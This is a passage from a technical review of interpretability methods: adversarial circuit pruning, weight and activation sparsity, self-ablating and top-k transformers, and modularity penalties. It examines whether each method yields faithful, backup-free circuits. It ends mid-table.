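Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a dense four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into pieces, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. They trained the pieces so that an adversary could ablate the ones labeled unimportant on a given input without changing the output much.

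They then pruned the pieces to explain single predictions, with and without an adversary. For the closing bracket in "< u , v >", pruning without an adversary kept only 14 pieces. This circuit predicted the bracket correctly when they ablated everything else, but failed completely when the adversary chose the ablations. The model also predicts a closing bracket right after "u". For that prediction, pruning with an adversary kept 162 pieces.

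The 14-piece circuit was incomplete, but the full model did use at least part of it. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated two of its pieces in the full model, the bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.046. Drori's examples suggest that pruning can also make nodes appear to have a role they do not have, so a small circuit could contain both real parts of a mechanism and artifacts.

A circuit that is more accurate than the full model may be unfaithful to it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that circuits pruned without an adversary often reached nearly 100% accuracy, well above the full model's. They think this problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Choosing the discarded parts' settings at random takes less compute than using an adversary, but it also often seemed to leave unfaithful circuits.

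Bushnaq and colleagues' own circuits do not fully pass the test either. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A circuit of 150 pieces, found with an adversary, gives it 1.000 when everything else is ablated and 0.443 when the adversary chooses the ablations. The whole decomposition is also robust only to a weak adversary. The KL divergence between its predictions and the model's, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 with 20 steps of optimization and 25 with 160 steps. They don't know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs, since a strong enough adversary can break a good explanation by exploiting noise.

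Adversarial pruning also might not reveal backups. If a circuit includes only one of two parallel copies, the task succeeds whether the other copy is on or off, so the circuit passes. A dormant backup outside the circuit also goes unnoticed, because it does little while the circuit is intact. Adversarial pruning therefore addresses circuits that work only because opposing components were removed, but researchers would still need to ablate the circuit in the full model to see whether something replaces it. Neither Drori nor Bushnaq and colleagues tried adversarial pruning on a weight-sparse model.

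### The same problems in an image model

Zhang, who removed weights from a vision transformer after training, also tested whether this made the model easier to interpret by measures other than circuit size. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, removing 70% of the weights left circuits with about 2.5 times fewer edges, but they used 42% of the nodes instead of 29%.

The other measures did not improve systematically. Individual neurons did not become more selective for one class of image, and neither did the features that a sparse autoencoder found. Zhang also tested attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. If a map is good, removing the marked pixels quickly lowers the model's confidence, and adding them to a blank image quickly raises it. The maps improved slightly when Zhang removed 10 or 30% of the weights, but not consistently beyond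 that.

A much revised version separates the effect of removing weights from that of the retraining that follows. Retraining a dense model in the same way made its late-layer neurons worse at distinguishing classes. Removing 70% of the weights had a smaller effect, making the neurons slightly better in one model and slightly worse in another. The attribution maps improved on the pixel-removal test but got worse on the pixel-adding test. Overall, the results still show no general benefit from sparsity.

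The revision also shows how much the search method affects circuit size. In one comparison, the circuits of a 90% sparse model appeared larger than the dense model's by 6.1% of the nodes in percentage-point terms when the search processed all the images of a class before any others. With the images shuffled, the difference was 1.5 points. The difference in the share of nodes reported in the first version of the study also mostly disappeared, falling to less than one point.

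In Zhang's version of the nonsense task, pruning had to find a circuit that labeled images of one class as an unrelated class, such as pizza as "zebra". The circuits reached 93% accuracy on new images with 19% of the dense model's nodes, and nearly the same accuracy in a 90% sparse model. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. This suggests that pruning can connect a distinction the model already makes to the wrong output, but cannot create a new distinction. Drori's nonsense circuit fits this pattern, because the model needs the gender of names for its ordinary predictions.

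Mean ablation does not prevent the problem, since these circuits used it. Zhang's solution is to train each circuit to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, which removes the reward for following a rule that the model does not follow. This training would not have kept the circuit from following the wrong rule in the indirect object task, where both rules agreed with most of the model's decisions on the prompts that Drori used for pruning.

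Zhang also confirmed that rescaling matters. Freezing LayerNorm's divisors lowered the accuracy of circuits trained on labels by 22.6 points in the dense model and 11.3 points in a 90% sparse one. Because the dense circuits relied more on rescaling, leaving the divisors unfrozen can bias a comparison between dense and sparse models. Exact freezing was unstable during the search, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the full model's value and the current one, which prevents amplification without this instability.

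Circuits found with these corrections did contain weights that matter to the model. Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining it, then restored some of those that belonged to one class's circuit. This undid 94% or 81% of the damage to that class, depending on how Zhang chose which weights to remove. Restoring the same number of similar weights outside the circuit undid only 8% or 6%.

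### Testing single weights without pruning

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablated one MLP weight at a time in the full model and asked whether a short description could predict where that weight matters. This avoided the problem of invented circuits because they didn't search for circuits.

For each weight, they measured how much setting it to zero changed the prediction at every position in a body of text. They gave a language model the contexts with the largest changes, which together made up 90% of the total effect. The language model wrote 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short programs, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". Each program says yes or no at every position, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could test it by restoring the weight only in certain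 places:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the program says yes − normal loss) ÷ (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

inverse = the same calculation with the weight on only where the program says no

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and ablating the weight everywhere raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the program outputs yes lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the passing mark of 0.75. A program also fails if it outputs yes at more than half of all positions, because one that always output yes would achieve full recovery without explaining anything. A program that output yes at random half of the time would score about 0.5.

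The best of 100 programs may have scored well by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested it on text that the language model had not seen. Their strictest test used ten separate samples of new text and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
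| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports that 17 to 35% of nonzero weights are interpretable in sparse models and 5 to 9% in dense ones. These figures match the results on one new sample. The stricter test widened the gap between sparse and dense models because much of the dense models' apparent interpretability depended on which text the researchers happened to use. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia.

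The percentages depend on which language model writes the programs, and differed by up to about 30 points when the researchers switched to another one, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. These results are better evidence for sparse training than small circuits are, because every measurement uses the full model with at most one weight removed. There are no combinations of ablations to choose from, so the method cannot create a mechanism by removing the parts of the model that counteract it.

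The study supports part of the OpenAI account of how the model closes strings. One weight in that circuit lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while a string is open. A program that could use only the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, since one token cannot show whether a string is open. One that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

Examining single weights can also reveal more than examining the neurons they feed. A neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, but some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit ones. A neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on related verbs such as "thought" and "believed".

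Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and about 90% in Drori's failed the strict test. Some of these may still be interpretable, because the programs could test for particular words nearby but not easily for meaning or for anything that depends on a long stretch of text. Many weights also had effects too small to measure reliably, including 66 of the 86 that feed Drori's verb neuron. But even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed in the sparse models.

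Redundancy could account for some of the failures, because the single-weight test cannot distinguish parallel copies from weights that really do nothing.

The higher pass rates in sparse models are therefore consistent with less redundancy but do not establish it. Each neuron in a sparse model has far fewer incoming connections, so each connection may matter more and be easier to describe even if the model has just as many backups. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation, because zero weights are trivially interpretable. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, this would be true even if none of the nonzero weights passed, so we learn little about those weights from it. Their descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it.

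## Limiting which units can be active during training

Activation sparsity limits how many of a network's units are active on any one input, whereas a weight budget limits how many connections the network has. The most direct way to enforce activation sparsity is a top-k gate, which keeps the k highest-ranked units and sets the others to zero. In small models, top-k gates have made neurons much easier to describe, with a modest loss of capability. The gates have not clearly removed backup computation, and the main studies did not measure self-repair.

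### How a cap differs from dropout

Dropout and a top-k gate both switch units off during training. Dropout switches them off at random, so a network does better if it keeps backups. A top-k gate leaves on only the k units most relevant to the input, using a measure of relevance that the network learns. The unit best suited to an input is then always available for it, so a backup has little value and training favors specialization.

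A cap also discourages copies that are active at the same time. If a layer can use eight neurons per token, two identical neurons take up two of the eight places, though one neuron with twice the output weight would have the same effect. The cap more directly prevents a layer from spreading a representation across many neurons, since 100 neurons cannot each add 0.02 logits for the same token if only eight can be active.

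A cap on active neurons does not restrict dormant backups, because a silent neuron doesn't count toward the cap, whereas its connections always count toward a weight budget. A gate could also create backups. If an experimenter silences one of the eight active neurons before the gate acts, the neuron ranked ninth becomes active. That neuron would contribute nothing until another was removed, though it might not do the same job. Silencing the neuron after the gate avoids this within the layer, but the ablation can still change which neurons rank highest in later layers.

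### Softmax linear units

An early attempt used a softer form of competition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function of the MLP neurons with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive fractions that sum to 1, and the largest inputs get by far the largest fractions. Multiplying each input by its fraction turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while a signal spread over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

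By itself, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after the activation function removed this loss in performance, even in a model with 50 billion parameters. To test interpretability, the researchers looked at the text on which a neuron was most active, without knowing which model it came from. They counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule seemed to explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

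LayerNorm probably let the network keep features that were spread across many neurons. If SoLU shrinks a whole pattern of activity to a quarter of its size, LayerNorm scales it back up to full strength. Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared neurons before and after LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", but after LayerNorm many of its weaker activations came from unrelated text. They suspected that the network still depended on many such spread features, which were now harder to find than in an ordinary model. They also became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

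Hidden features of this kind would mislead ablation studies, because someone who ablated only the clean-looking neurons could conclude that the layer did little else. A top-k gate prevents features from being hidden this way, because it sets the unselected units to exactly zero and LayerNorm cannot enlarge a zero.

### Why a strict cap can still give neurons several meanings

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the strictest possible cap. This made superposition impossible, because superposition relies on combinations of active neurons, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

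A neuron with two meanings can give better predictions than a neuron with one. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and its text contains four features, A to D, that are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce language models in which every neuron has a single meaning.

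The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With one neuron per feature, the loss could fall to zero and there would be no reason to combine features. Real text probably has more features than any practical layer has neurons, so a wider layer should reduce the shortage but not eliminate it.

This kind of polysemanticity is also less of a problem for ablation than redundancy is. If no other neuron carries its information, ablating a polysemantic neuron shows its full importance, although it damages two behaviors at once.

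### Self-ablating transformers

Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, use top-k gates only during training. The network processes each text in two versions. In the clean version every unit is on, while in the ablated version only the k highest-scoring units stay on. The gates apply to attention units as well as MLP neurons, and the network learns how to score them. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

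total loss = loss of the clean version + loss of the ablated version

The gates are on/off switches, like the masks used to prune weight-sparse models, so they have no useful gradient of their own. Training uses the gradient of a smooth function instead, a technique called a straight-through gradient. This allows training to raise the score of a unit that is off if turning it on would have lowered the loss.

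In the local version of the method, each layer's gates depend on the information that has reached it. In the global version, the network completes a clean pass before setting the gates for all layers. In both versions, the researchers remove the gates after training, which leaves an ordinary transformer. Its activations were less sparse overall than those of a normally trained model, so the method seems to have made units more specialized without making them less active.

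Ferrao and colleagues trained models with eight blocks on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories for children. An automated search for the indirect object circuit found 79 edges in the ordinary model and 30 in the local version with k = 4. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose 15%, from 5.73 to 6.58. In the worst version it reached 6.97, a 22% increase, although the paper reports a maximum of 20%.

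The drop in edges doesn't by itself show that the mechanism changed. The search removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold, and the researchers used only one threshold, 0.03. If an edge changes the output by 0.04 in the ordinary model, and all effects are 30% smaller in the self-ablating model, the same edge changes the output by 0.028 there and the search discards it, even though the mechanism is the same. A model that predicts less well may also be less confident about the right name, which could shrink the effects this way. The paper's main text and appendix also contradict each other on which way the threshold works.

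The counts also don't follow a simple pattern. The local version with k = 2 had 54 edges, more than with k = 4, and the global version with k = 8 had 70, only slightly fewer than the ordinary model. Counts at several thresholds would show whether the 30-edge model's advantage is real, but not whether the model has fewer parallel copies, because such searches tend to discard copies.

The training might even make the network tolerate ablation. The same weights have to predict the text both with every unit on and with most units off, so later layers are trained to work without much of their usual input. If they learn to compensate for what is missing, this self-repair would reduce the effect of removing an edge and could make the circuit look smaller.

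This method may produce less backup computation than dropout because the gates always remove the lowest-scoring units. The network is therefore never trained with its most important units missing, and those are the units researchers most want to ablate. Copies of them bring no direct benefit in the ablated version. But low-scoring units are on in the clean version, and nothing in the loss prevents them from repeating part of what the important ones do. Ferrao and colleagues did not test how well their models tolerate ablation or compare direct with total effects, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger.

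### What a permanent cap costs

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, keep the gate in place after training. Their models have five layers, and each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

V_in and V_out are weight matrices, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the K largest values. A layer has 256 · M neurons, where M is the width multiplier. The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, one for every combination of seven widths, from M = 1 to 64, and five caps, K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no cap at all. A simple formula fitted the results well:

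loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Wider layers lower the loss, and so do more active neurons, but width matters more. Lowering K from 64 to 8 without changing the width multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. To find how much extra width would cancel this increase, set the two losses equal:

M_new^(−0.038) · 8^(−0.015) = M_old^(−0.038) · 64^(−0.015)

M_new / M_old = (64 / 8)^(0.015 / 0.038) ≈ 8^0.39 ≈ 2.3

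The layers therefore need to be about 2.3 times as wide. Using the ends of the exponents' confidence intervals gives a range of 1.9 to 3 times.

This figure compares two capped models, and the penalty for having a cap at all is larger. The main Sparse Transformer, with M = 32 and K = 8, needs eight times the width of an uncapped model with M = 4 to reach the same loss. The extra width also takes more compute, since the layer has to calculate every neuron's activation to find the eight largest. Very wide layers also waste neurons. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9% of them almost never fired, even though the training regularly reset inactive ones.

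A different design can make wide layers take much less compute. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) uses a small gating network to choose neurons from a very large pool. The network scores two short lists and picks the best pairs, each of which stands for one neuron, so it doesn't have to score every neuron separately. Each layer has several parallel channels, each using eight neurons per token. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design improved perplexity over ordinary MLP layers at equal compute. It may still take longer to train, because current chips are designed for dense computation. Even so, a cap on active neurons is much more likely to be adopted than weight sparsity, which takes far more compute.

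### How readable the neurons are

The neurons of the main Sparse Transformer are far easier to describe than those of dense models. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to judge which of 20 other snippets activated the neuron. Half of the snippets did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score |
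|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 0.565 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the Sparse Transformer) | 0.605 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width as the Sparse Transformer) | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone explains little of the difference. The test is also stricter than the one for softmax linear units, because it includes snippets that activate the neuron less strongly or not at all. The result weakens the objection from Bricken and colleagues. However, children's stories need fewer features than general text, and with a score of 0.866, some neurons may still have more than one meaning.

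Korznikov and colleagues also did the reverse, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was spread mostly across about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mostly combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed features for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Ablating one neuron in such a layer slightly damages about 150 features and removes none of them. In the sparse layer, a single ablation can remove a whole feature if no other neuron has a copy.

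### What remained after removing a circuit

The Sparse Transformer's circuits are small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it with all other MLP neurons set to zero. A set of 11 neurons was enough. It included some that respond to words in the prompt, one for hunger and several that promote verbs. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit that preserved at least 95% of the answer's probability had 12 neurons. For one prompt, even 50 neurons were not enough to reach that level.

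They then ablated only the 11 neurons. The probability of "eat" fell to about a fifth of its original value, or 19%. Ablating 11 random neurons hardly changed it. The circuit is clearly important, but 19% is far above chance in a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, so other parts of the model also support the answer.

Those parts need not be dormant backups. The search stopped when the circuit was sufficient, so it may have left out neurons that also contributed to "eat" in the intact model. With a circuit of 20 neurons, the remaining probability was 14%. The search did not include attention heads, which could also have contributed. To identify backups, the researchers would have had to measure the other neurons' direct effects before and after the ablation.

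For some prompts, the circuit was barely necessary. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but ablating them left the answer with 90% of its original probability. For 5 of the 15 circuits that met the 95% standard, the answer kept at least a third of its probability after ablation. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same token.

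Probabilities can exaggerate such redundancy. If p is the answer's probability, its lead over all other tokens combined is log(p / (1 − p)) logits. Ablating the three "mirror" neurons reduced this lead from about 6.9 to 2.2, so they supplied most of it, but a lead of 2.2 logits still gives the answer a probability of 90%. This is consistent with neurons contributing in parallel and together supplying more than the answer requires, without any of them reacting to the loss of another. The same effect makes small circuits look more complete than they are. For example, the "eat" circuit could lose more than a logit of its lead and still keep 95% of the probability.

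The search also set ablated neurons to zero and selected the circuit by the probability of the right answer. Drori's results suggest that both choices can produce small circuits that work differently from the full model.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

Korznikov and colleagues do not report circuits for their dense models, so it is hard to tell how much the cap shrinks the circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small circuits in an ordinary dense model, Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 of its MLP neurons were almost completely sufficient and necessary for matching a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are".

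That is more than 12, but the model is much larger and its circuit covers many sentences instead of one. The count also depends on the method. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons inside the MLP as units than when they used the channels of its output, and a better estimate of each neuron's importance reduced the size further. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP, and finds that many of their features track one of the MLP's own neurons. Some of the readable structure attributed to sparse training may therefore already exist in dense models.

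### Attention and the residual stream

A cap on active MLP neurons does not limit attention heads, which is where Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backup name movers. The Sparse Transformer and Schug's models have ordinary attention, so they could contain just as many backup heads. Self-ablating transformers are an exception because they also gate attention units.

A separate cap for each layer also permits copies of a computation in different layers, because units active in one layer don't count toward another layer's cap. Schug tested a small model on facts from TinyStories, such as "The turtle was slow". Swapping the set of active neurons for the set chosen for another noun had a much larger effect when done in all four layers together than in any single layer. This could mean that several layers store the same fact, or that each layer computes a different part of it.

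The residual stream is harder to make readable. Elhage and colleagues explain that nothing in an ordinary transformer gives the stream's individual channels special meaning. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same predictions, so there is no pressure for a feature to occupy one channel. Gao and colleagues note that the mild activation cap in the weight-sparse models does not directly make the stream sparse either.

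In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models in which each layer except the last two passes on only its 64 largest values, out of 1,024 or 2,048. Individual channels became more specialized. One channel responded to "work" across nearly all the layers, and increasing its value made the model write about work.

Performance fell much more than with a cap on neurons. In the larger 24-layer model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%. Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as competitive, with differences of just a few points, but that is wrong for this test, where the difference was 31 points. They increased channels to change the model's output and did not ablate them, so their results do not show whether a feature with its own channel also has a copy elsewhere.

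## Training for separate modules

Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups of units with few connections between them. If the groups don't interact at all, ablating one cannot trigger compensation in another, because no other group receives its output. Researchers have tried to build such networks by penalizing connections between groups, by penalizing the length of connections, and by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. The two penalties have produced smaller circuits, mostly in very small networks. For the third approach, gradient routing, there is better evidence that ablating a part removes what it was meant to hold, but developers have to decide in advance what to separate.

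### What separation does not prevent

A perfectly modular network can still contain redundancy. If two unconnected groups both promote the right answer, ablating one removes exactly its direct effect, but the other can keep the answer right. Separation only stops a backup in one group from reacting to a loss in another.

Training for separate modules doesn't limit the connections between units in the same group, so one unit can still back up another, or several can share a distributed representation. Ablating the whole group avoids these problems but shows only what the group does, not how it does it.

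Transformers are also hard to separate completely, because all their parts share the residual stream and its normalization.

### Measuring and penalizing connections between groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. They measure how well the graph divides into groups X₁ to X_k by the normalized cut:

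n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections between group i and the rest of the network. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so it counts internal connections twice. If two groups each have internal connections of total strength 4.5, and the connections between them have total strength 1, each volume is 10 and the n-cut is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a boundary, here 10%.

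Finding the best grouping exactly would take too long, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation based on the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the connections. The k-th smallest eigenvalue is low when the network divides easily into k groups. It also has a gradient with respect to the weights, so they could add it to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + 0.1 · (λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)

They tested this on small MLPs that classify handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and measured the n-cut with 12 groups. They also shuffled each network's weights within layers and measured the n-cut again, to see whether the groups came from the arrangement of the weights or only from their sizes. Each row below is an average over ten networks.

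| Training | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Strength crossing boundaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 84% | 95.7% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 74% | 95.9% |
| 90% of weights removed | 7.11 | 7.43 | 59% | 93.4% |
| Penalty and 90% removed | 5.51 | 6.31 | 46% | 89.6% |

The penalty alone did not reduce accuracy, but the resulting networks were less clusterable than random rearrangements of their own weights. They were more clusterable than the rearrangements only when Filan and colleagues also removed most of the weights, and then the penalty reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, which they describe as little loss. Even in the most modular networks, nearly half of the connection strength ran between groups, so ablating one group would disturb the others a lot.

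Another method takes less compute and changes only the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. They then trained the networks as usual. This made MLPs more clusterable with no loss of test accuracy, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

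### Dropout makes networks more modular

Dropout encourages networks to keep copies of the same computation, and it also made the MLPs more clusterable. When 90% of the weights were removed and the neurons were divided into four groups, training with dropout lowered the n-cut from 2.00 to 1.84 on handwritten digits and from 1.88 to 1.73 on pictures of clothing. Filan and colleagues found the same pattern with 7, 10 and 12 groups.

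They did not establish why. One possibility is that two independent copies of a computation are easier to divide into groups than a single shared mechanism. If so, a method that selects for modularity could select for redundancy.

Clusters can also form because parts of a network compute different things. Filan and colleagues placed two digit images side by side and trained some networks to name the digit, which was the same in both images, and others to add the two digits modulo 10. Addition requires information from both images, and the networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions. The n-cut alone cannot show whether two clusters compute different things or the same thing.

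### The clusterability loss

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, used a simpler penalty, which Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, later revised. The 2025 version divides a layer's input and output units into k groups and calculates

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

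loss = prediction loss − λ · C

With four equal groups, random weights give C ≈ 0.25, and fully separate groups give C = 1. The 2024 version, called enmeshment loss, used the weights instead of their squares, so positive and negative weights could cancel. The printed formula also added the share of weight inside groups to the loss, which would discourage grouping. This is presumably a mistake, because the trained networks reached a clusterability of 0.99.

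In 2024 the researchers trained a network for one pass over the data, grouped its units with a clustering algorithm, and trained the network for ten more passes with the penalty. In 2025 they found that the clustering made no lasting difference, so they assigned units to groups arbitrarily before training. Training then organized the network's computation to fit those groups.

The main result is for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. An automated search removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing a class. The circuits left in an ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one, with a range of 33 to 90% across classes, so the clustered circuits were just over a third smaller. For handwritten digits, the per-class differences averaged about 38%, and the difference for one digit was only 8%. The 2024 and 2025 papers give identical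 figures for CIFAR-10, so the second is not a replication of the first.

Both papers report no decrease in overall performance on these tasks, but neither gives a table comparing accuracy with and without the penalty. The clustered CIFAR-10 network was over 95% accurate on every class. That is far higher than a network with a single convolutional layer normally reaches on new images, so it was probably measured on the training images.

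A small transformer also learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully clustered. In larger language models, the researchers applied the penalty only during fine-tuning and only to the MLP matrices. With four groups, Pythia-70M's clusterability rose from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97 after two passes over the data.

A score of 0.97 suggests more separation than there is, because small weights contribute very little once squared. If all weights within groups were one size and all weights between groups were another, C = 0.97 would mean that each weight between groups was about a tenth as large as one within a group. But four equal groups have three times as many possible connections between them as within them, so the connections between groups would still make up about a quarter of the total connection strength. Attention heads, which the penalty did not cover, could also carry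 information between groups.

### Whether the clusters specialize

Golechha and colleagues tested what each cluster does by setting its activations to zero, or by setting those of all the other clusters to zero. On CIFAR-10, one of the four clusters was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. The February 2025 version of the paper concluded that clusters specialize. But the published results cover only the clustered network, so they could not show that its clusters were more specialized than arbitrary groups of units in an ordinary network.

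The researchers later retitled the paper *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* and changed this conclusion. According to the new abstract, clustered models form smaller circuits but do not show more task specialization. Smaller circuits would also appear if the penalty only left fewer large weights to count, as happened when Zhang removed weights from a vision transformer.

The test on GPT-2 small may even point to more redundancy in the modular model. For each of 1,000 samples, the researchers left on one of four MLP clusters at a time and checked whether the model was still right. The main text of the February version describes the results as the number of clusters needed for a correct prediction, usually one or two in the modular model and often three or four in the ordinary one. An appendix describes the same numbers as how many clusters failed when left on alone, which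 would mean that more of the modular model's clusters could predict correctly on their own.

According to the appendix, two or three of the modular model's four clusters could typically each perform the task alone. A sufficiency test would give this result if the clusters were parallel copies, but also if the clustered MLPs barely mattered and the attention heads did most of the computation. Turning off all four clusters together would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that test.

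### Charging for the length of connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, do not assign neurons to groups. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied dropout.) Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive, much as long nerve fibers cost a brain energy and volume. For two neurons in adjacent layers with horizontal positions x and x′, the length is

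d = A · |x − x′| + y

where y is the distance between layers and A sets how much horizontal distance matters. Training then minimizes

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ d · |w|

plus a similar charge for biases. In the experiment on modular addition, A was 2 and y was 0.5. A connection straight up to the next layer had a length of 0.5, while one that also crossed half the width of the layer had a length of 1.5, so the same weight cost three times as much. If A is 0, the penalty reduces to an ordinary L1 penalty.

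Gradient descent can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons far apart. So every 200 steps, the algorithm tests whether swapping any of the neurons with the largest total weights with another neuron in the same layer would lower the cost. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so a swap does not change what the network computes.

The penalty should discourage duplicate neurons to some extent, because splitting a signal between two neurons increases the total absolute weight, even if the neurons are right next to each other. The absolute weights add up to 2 for one neuron that passes on a signal of 1, and to 2.83 for two neurons that each pass on half of it. Weight decay penalizes both arrangements equally.

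Some of the resulting networks were simple enough to read from a diagram. When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts. A network that separated two crescent-shaped groups of points ended up with six useful hidden neurons. Liu and colleagues removed its remaining weights one at a time, and every removal could cause errors. Training without backups is meant to produce this result, though this network had only two inputs.

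Other networks were less cleanly separated. A small transformer that estimated the slope of a line from one example stored the slope across several neurons, and no single neuron was enough to determine it. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. Its accuracy was 100% with all three, but removing one lowered it to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which.

Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting for error correction, but if three voters were each right on their own, removing one would not change the answer. The large drops suggest that each module supplies partial evidence and that the network needs all three, so for the purposes of ablation they are not parallel copies. With two modules, the network still did much better than chance, which is under 2%.

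Training for separate modules lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5 to 98.0% and left it at 100% on three other classification tasks. The error in fitting formulas grew more, by a factor of about 8 in one case and 11 in another, but stayed low. All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours.

### Automated circuit discovery on these networks

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find in MLPs that classify handwritten digits. To find a circuit for detecting circles, the search ran a network on a digit such as 3, set neurons one at a time to their values on an 8, and kept those that moved the output closest to the output for 8. A second task used pairs such as 9 and 4 to look for straight-line detectors.

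| Training | Output error, circles | Output error, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
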